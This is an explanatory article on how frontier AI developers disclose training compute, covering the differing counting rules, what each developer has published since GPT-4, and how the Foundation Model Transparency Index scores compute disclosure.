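# Public disclosure of training compute by frontier AI developers, and how far outsiders can check it

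## What a training compute total counts

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers and researchers usually express it as one number, the training compute total, which has 26 digits or more for the largest language models. Most leading developers have stopped publishing that number since OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), an annual assessment of what AI companies disclose, lists training compute among the subjects companies are most opaque about. Some developers still publish a total, and outside researchers estimate others, but both kinds of figure depend on which computation their authors chose to include.

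### Units and stages of training

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and readers easily confuse the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need around a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

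Chips run below their peak speed during training because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a chip achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50% in its methods page, *Estimation*.

Developers often report their hardware use in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates a total of roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30%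 utilisation, the same chip-hours would give about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a chip-hour count alone does not determine the total.

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model handles text as tokens, which are often parts of words. In training, the computer runs tokens through the model to get a prediction (the forward pass), then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. More parameters and more tokens both mean more FLOP, so a developer can work out its total either from those two quantities or from chip-hours.

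Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning. This second stage includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. Developers also use a good deal of computation to support both stages, including trial runs, producing training data, and training other models that help to train this one.

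Regulators, researchers and rivals want the total for different reasons. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler favour compute as the threshold measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because cutting it generally yields a weaker model. Researchers use totals to study how capability grows with scale. A rival company or government may want the total as evidence that a developer is holding back as it claims. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how some governments would see an advantage in breaking an agreement to limit AI, so the others would want proof that no training run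 exceeds an agreed size. They regard tests of the models themselves as a more direct measure of progress. Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a low total is only partial evidence of restraint.

### One model, several honest totals

Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring a model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reached the same conclusion. Without a standard method, two people can correctly add up the compute of the same model and publish different totals.

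Until recently, it mattered little whether a training compute total included post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They added that the research linking compute to performance measured pretraining compute, and that other companies fine-tune a finished model many times, which would require a new measurement each time. Reasoning models have weakened the argument that post-training compute is small enough to leave out. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. In a newsletter post, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three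 to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

The compute that a pretraining-only total omits may also produce unusually large gains for its size. The same post compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that the writers believe OpenAI built on it. They estimate that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting the model work for longer on each answer. Still, the example is a reason not to treat a pretraining total as a measure of what the finished model can do.

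Whether a total should include failed runs and experiments depends on what it is for. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends a much broader count that includes all the compute a project uses, except compute used to create existing open resources or solely to reduce risks to society. The narrower rule suits someone comparing finished models, but it is less useful to a rival, because a developer could report a modest final run after a year of very large experiments whose lessons would carry over to its next model.

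Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Generating this data also takes compute. For phi-4, which is known for its heavy use of synthetic data, the joint post estimates that generation took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. A related technique, distillation, trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". This requires compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the outputs, and train the student on them. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's own run would therefore give a total about thirty times smaller than one that included the teacher's training. Either count is defensible. The student could not have reached its ability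 with so little compute without the teacher, but if a teacher had five students, its training would be included in five totals, and a reader who summed them would count the same work five times.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for any given token. The parameters used for that token are called active parameters. Epoch AI bases its operation counts on the active experts because the idle ones perform no arithmetic. For a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, a calculation from the full count would overstate compute about fifteenfold. The full count is the wrong one to use, so readers need to know which parameter count a total is based on before comparing it with anything else.

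Chips can store each number in more or fewer bits, and they perform more operations per second on the shorter formats. Epoch AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission all count every operation equally and reject giving less weight to operations on shorter numbers. Precision still matters when estimating compute from chip-hours, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers left out such details, Epoch AI puts the possible effect at a factor of four. Totals also depend on how a source counts the combined multiply-and-add that chips carry out as one step. Epoch AI counts it as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers state chip speeds, but some sources count it as one and so report half the total.

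The last category is operations that the chips repeat to save memory. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Developers therefore often discard many of these results and recalculate them during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing. This adds to the operations the chips perform but doesn't make the finished model more capable. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which an operator declares 10^25 FLOP for a training run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Their 50% gap is on the large side. If the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, repeating every forward pass once adds only a third.

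In that example, a developer who calculates from the model's size and data correctly gets 10^25 FLOP, and an inspector who measures what the chips did correctly gets 1.5 × 10^25. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP utilisation, which they calculate from the tokens processed, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which they measure on the chip and which includes repeated calculations. Scher and Thiergart want data centres to show that their declared work accounts for all their chips' time. The distinction matters for this check because an unexplained 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be harmless recomputation or a second, undeclared training run.

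The table shows how these choices add to the compute total for a hypothetical model whose pretraining took 10^25 FLOP. The post-training share is based on DeepSeek's R1 and the synthetic data on phi-4. The figures for experiments and the teacher model are assumptions.

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining only, with repeated operations | 1.5 × 10^25 |
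| Pretraining and post-training | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus failed runs and experiments | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The highest total is more than ten times the lowest. Two of the rows give 1.5 × 10^25 for unrelated reasons, so two published numbers can match without measuring the same thing.

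### Three definitions in use

Epoch AI, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the European Commission each define differently what counts towards a training compute total. Most totals that readers are likely to see follow one of these three definitions or a close variant.

Epoch AI wants figures that it can compare across hundreds of models, many of which have little documentation. It describes its total as the sum of pretraining and post-training compute, excluding extras such as synthetic data generation. If a developer built on an existing pretrained model, Epoch AI includes the base model's compute. According to its methods page, however, the database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. This seems inconsistent with a total that includes post-training, so anyone who takes a number from the database should look at both columns.

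The Transparency Index scores disclosure and does not estimate compute. Wan and colleagues use one indicator for the compute of the final training run and another for all the compute used to build the model, including experiments. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reprints the detailed wording for the final run, which requires the developer to state the amount to one significant figure, describe how it measured or estimated it, and cover "all model stages". The requirement to describe the method is strict in practice. When Islam and Zaman applied the wording in their own audit, Meta's Llama 3.1 failed because the report did not explain how Meta had arrived at its published figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. The precision requirement is looser, since a developer could correctly round anything from 0.95 × 10^25 to just under 1.5 × 10^25 to "1 × 10^25".

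The Commission's rules are the most detailed of the three, because a legal duty depends on them. The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, with an annex that explains how a developer should test its model against the 10^25 threshold. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and in particular any compute that directly updates its parameters. Post-training therefore counts. Generating synthetic data also counts if the data are not publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. If a developer merges several models or starts from the parameters of an existing one, the compute that went into those parameters counts too.

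The European Commission also lists compute that a developer need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
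- recomputation to save memory.

Some of these boundaries are debatable. The list excludes training a teacher model but doesn't mention running it to produce outputs for the student, which the general rule seems to include. The joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind objects to the treatment of reward models, which can take substantial compute and can largely determine how well reinforcement learning works. Because the guidelines use the phrase "need not", a developer that counts its recomputation and one that leaves it out can both be following them.

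A developer may estimate its total from either its chips or the model's architecture, as long as its best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. If it reports 10^25 FLOP, the actual total could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25, so two models with the same reported total could differ by a factor of almost two. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% tolerance is not directly comparable, because it applies to simplifications in the calculation, such as leaving out minor parts of the model, and not to the error of the whole estimate.

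| | Epoch AI | Wan and colleagues, final-run indicator | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Included, though fine-tuning has its own column | Included | Included |
| Failed runs and experiments | Excluded | Covered by a separate indicator | Need not count |
| Generating synthetic data | Excluded | No specific rule | Included if the data are private |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | No specific rule | Need not count |
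| Number precision | All operations equal | No specific rule | All operations equal |
| Repeated operations | Absent when Epoch AI counts from the architecture | No specific rule | Need not count |
| Accuracy | A confidence band for each entry | One significant figure | Within 30% |

The European rules tell developers how to count training compute, but few of the figures become public because regulators generally do not publish what companies file with them. The Commission undertakes to keep confidential the data it obtains through supervision and enforcement, to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public safety. An American executive order of 2023, since withdrawn, likewise had developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report to the government. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies could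 disclose the expected FLOP of a large run before it begins, either to everyone or only to trusted parties such as their home governments.

### When evidence confirms or refutes a figure

Evidence is independent if it does not depend on the developer's claims. Independent evidence confirms a compute figure if it makes the alternatives unlikely, and refutes the figure if the two cannot both be true. Recalculating a total from the developer's published parameter and token counts can expose an arithmetic error or an inconsistency, but it cannot show that the counts are true.

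Much evidence neither confirms nor refutes a declared compute total. If a developer declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP and outsiders use its hardware and spending to estimate between 0.7 and 6 × 10^25, the estimate is consistent with the declaration but does not confirm it. The estimate gives no strong reason to prefer the developer's number to 10^25 or 4 × 10^25. A range of 1.7 to 2.4 × 10^25 would confirm the figure for most purposes. Proof that the developer's chips could have performed no more than 10^25 FLOP in the time available would refute it.

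Which possible totals need to be ruled out depends on the question. A regulator may care only whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, and an estimate of 1.5 to 6 × 10^25 is enough to show that it has, despite the fourfold range. A developer that says it is holding back is claiming that its compute was no more than a certain amount. Outsiders can refute this claim by showing that the developer must have used more, but to confirm it they need evidence that every larger amount is unlikely. The larger amounts include compute outside the declared total, such as experiments, a teacher model or an unannounced second model. Even a well-confirmed total for one model therefore gives outsiders little information about the developer's work as a whole.

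Checking a declared compute total requires evidence with the same scope as the declared figure. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and an inspector finds that its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, the inspector must rule out recomputation, post-training and synthetic data generation as explanations for the difference before concluding that the developer lied.

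## What developers have published since GPT-4

### Disclosure before GPT-4

In 2020, OpenAI published the figures and method needed to recalculate GPT-3's training compute. An appendix to the paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists 174.6 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The total comes from multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by six FLOP. Two of the six are for one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the other four are for the backward pass. The calculation leaves out the attention operation because it typically uses less than 10% of the compute.

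The same appendix lists training compute totals for nine models from other developers, including Google's BERT and T5. OpenAI could calculate these totals because those developers had also published their models' parameter and token counts.

Google was still disclosing these details in 2022, when it released PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a study of abilities that appear only in larger models, lists PaLM at 780 billion tokens and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's total. It also lists parameters, tokens and FLOP for Google's LaMDA and for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla only 70 billion, but their compute totals are almost equal, at 5.5 and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about four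 times as many tokens.

OpenAI broke with earlier practice in March 2023, when it declined in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report therefore omitted both the training compute and the details an outsider would have needed to calculate it. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that its training data included public internet text and licensed material. It also said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

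### How to find and classify a disclosure

Developers often spread their statements about a model over several documents. The technical report, if there is one, usually has the most detail. The model card, a shorter document released with the model, may have figures that the report lacks. Announcement posts sometimes include a chip count or a comparison with an earlier model. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model from the downloaded files. For some closed models, the best public evidence of training compute is a remark about cost.

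The most useful disclosure is a total in FLOP, with an explanation of what it covers and how it was calculated. The American start-up Inflection reported a total of about 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in its post announcing the model. If a developer doesn't say which stages of training a total covers, it may not include post-training.

Parameter and token counts together are nearly as useful as a figure for total compute, because a reader can multiply them, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. For a mixture-of-experts model, the reader needs the number of active parameters. Chip-hours require more guesswork, mainly about utilisation. A chip count without a duration is less useful still. Mistral, a French developer, said it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but a 90-day run would use three times as much compute as a 30-day one.

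Some developers disclose a model's training compute only relative to that of an earlier model, so any estimate of the total is no more precise than the figure for the earlier model. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, whose total OpenAI has never published. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, below the European Union's threshold. Epoch AI instead lists the model at 10^25, which is equal to the threshold, because it assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2.

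Training cost is also an indirect measure of compute, because converting it into FLOP requires assuming a price per chip-hour as well as a utilisation rate. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range, based on Anthropic's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

A developer may also say that a model's training compute is above or below a legal threshold, which limits the total in one direction only. A model below 10^26 FLOP could have used 9 × 10^25 or a hundredth of that. The meaning of the statement also depends on which models it covers and whether it includes post-training.

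Finally, the developer may have published nothing that bears on compute, which does not mean the training run was small. Epoch AI gives no specific figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, but it believes each took more than 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips to train at that scale.

Epoch AI's database has a field for the source of each total, which is a quick way to see what kind of evidence exists. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a set of charts based on that database, explains the labels:

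| Label | Evidence behind the total |
|---|---|
| Reported | The developer published the total |
| Operation counting | Parameters, training data or architecture |
| Hardware | Training time or type of chip |
| Cost | The training budget |
| Benchmarks | The model's test scores |

These labels describe how Epoch AI obtained a number, not necessarily how much the developer disclosed. Our World in Data reduces them to two categories, counting a model as "reported by the developer" if its labels include "Reported" and as "estimated by Epoch AI" otherwise. A model whose developer published its parameter and token counts but no compute figure can therefore fall into the same category as one whose developer published nothing.

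### The record by developer

Epoch AI's list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train shows how far disclosure had fallen by mid-2025. Epoch AI took the total directly from the developer for only one model, Inflection-2. It calculated seven more totals from parameter counts and dataset sizes, including one for Llama 3.1, for which Meta had also published a total. It gave no figure for eight models. It based the other 17 totals on hardware, cost, test scores, comparisons with other models, or a mix of these.

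The table shows what developers themselves published about a selection of models. For mixtures of experts, the active parameters are in brackets.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | None |
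| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, pretraining only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Not given | Not given | Ten times that of earlier leading models |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Not given | Not given | Cost only |
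| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | Not given | Not given | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 400 billion (17 billion) | About 22 trillion | 2.4 million chip-hours on the H100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | No total |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | No total |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion (5 billion) | "Trillions" | 2.1 million chip-hours on the H100 |
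| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | Not given | 3,000 H200 chips, no duration |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | 2026 | Not given | Not given | Below 10^26 FLOP |

Epoch AI's list includes eight OpenAI models, but OpenAI did not supply a training compute total for any of them. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate on hardware and training time, and its GPT-4o estimate on test scores. It gives no estimate for GPT-4.1, o1, o3 or the video model Sora. OpenAI disclosed more about the training of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, than about its largest runs. The chip-hours in the gpt-oss-120b model card imply 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 to 50% utilisation, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

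Google stopped publishing compute totals for its main models after PaLM. In its report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, it said only that the model took significantly less training compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 1.5 Pro and 5.0 × 10^25 for 1.0 Ultra fit that statement, but so would many other pairs of numbers, so the statement is only weak support for the estimates. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Google also released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments.

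Meta published more about Llama 3.1 than any other large Western developer did about a comparable model, including parameters, tokens, chip-hours and total training compute. For Llama 4, the next generation, Meta published a model card with token counts and chip-hours, which let an outsider estimate the compute, but no technical report or detailed account of training like the one for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, while the model was still in training.

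xAI has mostly disclosed compute through comparisons and public remarks. It announced Grok 3 as having taken ten times the compute of earlier leading models, without naming them. If it meant models like GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the claim implies about 3.8 × 10^26. Epoch AI's own estimate is 4.6 × 10^26, from training time, hardware and statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. Despite the lack of a published total, Epoch AI rates this estimate as high-precision, because xAI has been unusually talkative about its data centre.

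Mistral tends to publish the size of its open-weight models but not how much data they were trained on. Epoch AI had to estimate the first Mistral Large's training compute from its training cost and the chip rental prices charged by Scaleway, arriving at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI based its estimate on test scores and details of the earlier model and the training cluster.

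The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have often published enough for an outsider to calculate total training compute. DeepSeek's V3 report gives total and active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours. It also states that its cost figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments, a distinction many developers don't address. Moonshot and Alibaba published parameter and token counts for Kimi K2 and Qwen3, respectively. Epoch AI treats the compute of some earlier Chinese models as known, including DeepSeek-V2 at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and uses those figures to check its method of estimating compute from test scores.

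Developers can release a model's parameters without revealing anything else about its training. Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta as quite opaque overall, although open developers tend to disclose more than closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but cannot tell from the files how many tokens the developer used to train it.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

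Until late 2026, outsiders estimated the compute of Anthropic's models mainly from test scores and a few remarks about money. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". He added that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training it, so the figure does not leave out the cost of an expensive teacher model.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish, who had led the analysis of model scaling for GPT-3 at OpenAI, also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and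 that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

McCandlish's statement is about a threshold. It covers "most" models, which allows for exceptions, but does not name any. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, summarised the claim as applying to Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part". Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken of most Claude models released that year, which is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more. Nesov thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5. These are guesses, and a statement about most of Anthropic's models cannot settle whether its most capable model is an exception.

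backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training, so it covers more of the training process than Meta's pretraining total for Llama 3.1.

The statement changed at least one outside estimate. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, and afterwards lowered the guess to about 25,000. A low figure also helped Anthropic, because it reflected well on the company's engineering and supported McCandlish's argument for a lower legal threshold. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models, and that large developers' models should come under regulation from 10^25 FLOP. However, the lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and McCandlish expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

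OpenAI and then Anthropic recently published records of another measure of their progress, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's record is in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes data on how the company divides its compute between uses. Neither the loss records nor the data on compute use give the training compute of a particular model.

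### Our World in Data's charts

In December 2026, Our World in Data published *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), which includes a chart of the training compute of notable models since 1950, based on Epoch AI's database. The chart uses different colours for totals reported by developers and Epoch AI's estimates. Most of the points are estimates, and few are developer-reported totals.

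The chart also omits half of the models because researchers could not produce even an estimate for them, according to Ritchie (2026) in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a summary of the article. The missing models are mostly frontier models, so the chart is least complete for the models readers are most likely to need. A trend line through its points describes only the models that someone could estimate.

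A second chart shows a timeline of the leading models. No developer had reported a total for any of them, and almost every leading model of the past year lacked even a crude estimate. McCandlish's statement, made three days before the article, would not have filled any of these gaps because it gave no total and named no model.

Epoch AI has found that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet in September 2026, it still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether developers have since completed larger runs without publishing enough for anyone to estimate them, or have made progress with less compute, as McCandlish says Anthropic has.

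The available estimates vary in quality. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler warn that they can be off by a factor of 30 or more, but this applies to the least certain group. Epoch AI labels each entry as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% confidence intervals that extend to a factor of three either way for confident entries, ten for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. The label reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a well-supported compute figure can carry a low-confidence label if the dataset size is unknown.

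The charts understate disclosure because Our World in Data's two categories can group a model like Kimi K2, for which Moonshot published the parameter and token counts, with one for which Epoch AI had only test scores. Readers can look up the method behind an estimate in Epoch AI's database before concluding that the developer disclosed nothing.

### Reasons for withholding

Competition is the reason developers have given most clearly for withholding training compute. OpenAI cited it in 2023. In 2026, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside, but judged the issue important enough to outweigh it. 凤凰网 also reports that major AI companies generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

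Neither company has explained in detail how a rival would use a compute total. One plausible answer is that rivals can already test a model's abilities, so they could use the total to judge how efficiently the developer trains. If a rival learned that a strong model had taken only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would know that a more efficient method existed and was worth looking for, but not what the method was. A total is much less useful to a competitor than the model's architecture or the composition of its training data. OpenAI gave the same explanation for withholding all of these, but it is a stronger reason to withhold the architecture and data details than the total.

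OpenAI's other stated reason was safety, which it did not explain in detail either. It may have been concerned that technical details would help others build dangerous models, which applies mainly to details of the method, or that they would encourage a race. Disclosing total training compute could encourage a race, since a very large figure might prompt rivals to spend more, and a surprisingly small one might attract developers who had thought frontier models were beyond their means. On LessWrong, backslashN called McCandlish's figure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large amounts of compute.

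Legal exposure is another possible motive for secrecy, but this is an inference, since neither OpenAI, in the GPT-4 report, nor McCandlish gave it as a reason. A developer might prefer not to publish a total close to a legal threshold, because outsiders could then dispute whether the model had crossed it. Withholding the total from the public would not avoid the European rules, however, since the developer must still notify the Commission. Copyright is a stronger legal reason for secrecy about training data, because a detailed description of a dataset could help an author or publisher sue, while a total in FLOP does not show whose work is in the data.

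Difficulty of measurement is a weak excuse for a large developer not to publish its training compute. As Ritchie points out, these companies already have to know how much compute they use for regulatory reporting. Comparing their totals could still be misleading if they differ in scope, but a developer can address this by stating what its total includes, as DeepSeek did for the cost of V3.

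## How transparency indices score compute disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of what AI companies disclose, scores each company out of 100, with nine points for compute. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can build many products on, such as GPT-4 or Llama. In October 2026, a smaller audit applied some of the index's criteria to successive releases of open models.

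### How the Index works

Researchers at Stanford University, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton University produce the Index, according to its project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The team has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose that CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with companies in the Index, including IBM and Google, and report that the partnerships did not affect the results.

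Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about whether a company has disclosed something specific, and each yes earns one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use. The team scores each company on one flagship model.

The team has gathered its evidence differently in each edition. In 2023, it searched for public information about 10 companies. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 14 developers answered the questions themselves in written reports. On average, each developer's report included previously unpublished information for about 17 of the 100 indicators. Compute was one of the areas that gained most, as several companies disclosed FLOP totals and hardware for the first time.

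Fewer companies cooperated in 2025. The team contacted 23, and only seven submitted reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists six others for which the team wrote reports: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

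Two team members score each answer separately and then settle any differences. In 2025, they agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions. Companies can then clarify or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points in 2025. A low score can therefore be partly due to a company making little effort to take part. The team publishes its reasoning as well as the scores. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, shows the score for each question alongside OpenAI's answer and an example of an acceptable one.

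### The compute indicators

The indicator that matters most for a training compute total is whether the developer discloses "the amount of compute used in the model's final training run". The table summarises what this and the other eight compute indicators require.

| Indicator | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Final training run | A compute total to one significant digit, with the method |
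| Including research and development | Compute used to build the model, including experiments |
| Duration | Both the elapsed time and the chip-hours, with the type of chip |
| Hardware | The number and type of chips used for this model |
| Provider | Who supplied the computers |
| Energy | Energy used in the final run |
| Carbon | Carbon emitted in the final run |
| Water | Clean water used in the final run |
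| Internal allocation | How the developer divided compute between its teams |

A developer gets no partial credit. If it names its chips but not how many it used, it earns nothing for hardware, and if it gives chip-hours but not the number of days or weeks, it earns nothing for duration. Scoring is more lenient for figures that a supplier holds. A developer that trains on rented computers can earn the energy point without publishing a number if it says it doesn't know its energy use and names the supplier.

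Two indicators outside this group can be more useful for estimating compute: the size of the training data and basic properties of the model, including its number of parameters. A developer can earn both points without earning the point for total compute, and outsiders can then calculate the total from what it disclosed.

### Scores by company

The table gives total scores for all three editions and the 2025 compute scores, which Wan and colleagues publish as percentages. A dash means the 2025 paper gives no score for that year. AI21's 2024 score is a range because Stanford CRFM says only that it fell by less than 10 points.

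| Company and 2025 model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Compute points in 2025, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | – | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | – | 56 | 72 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | 2 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 36 | 51 | 46 | 0 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 |
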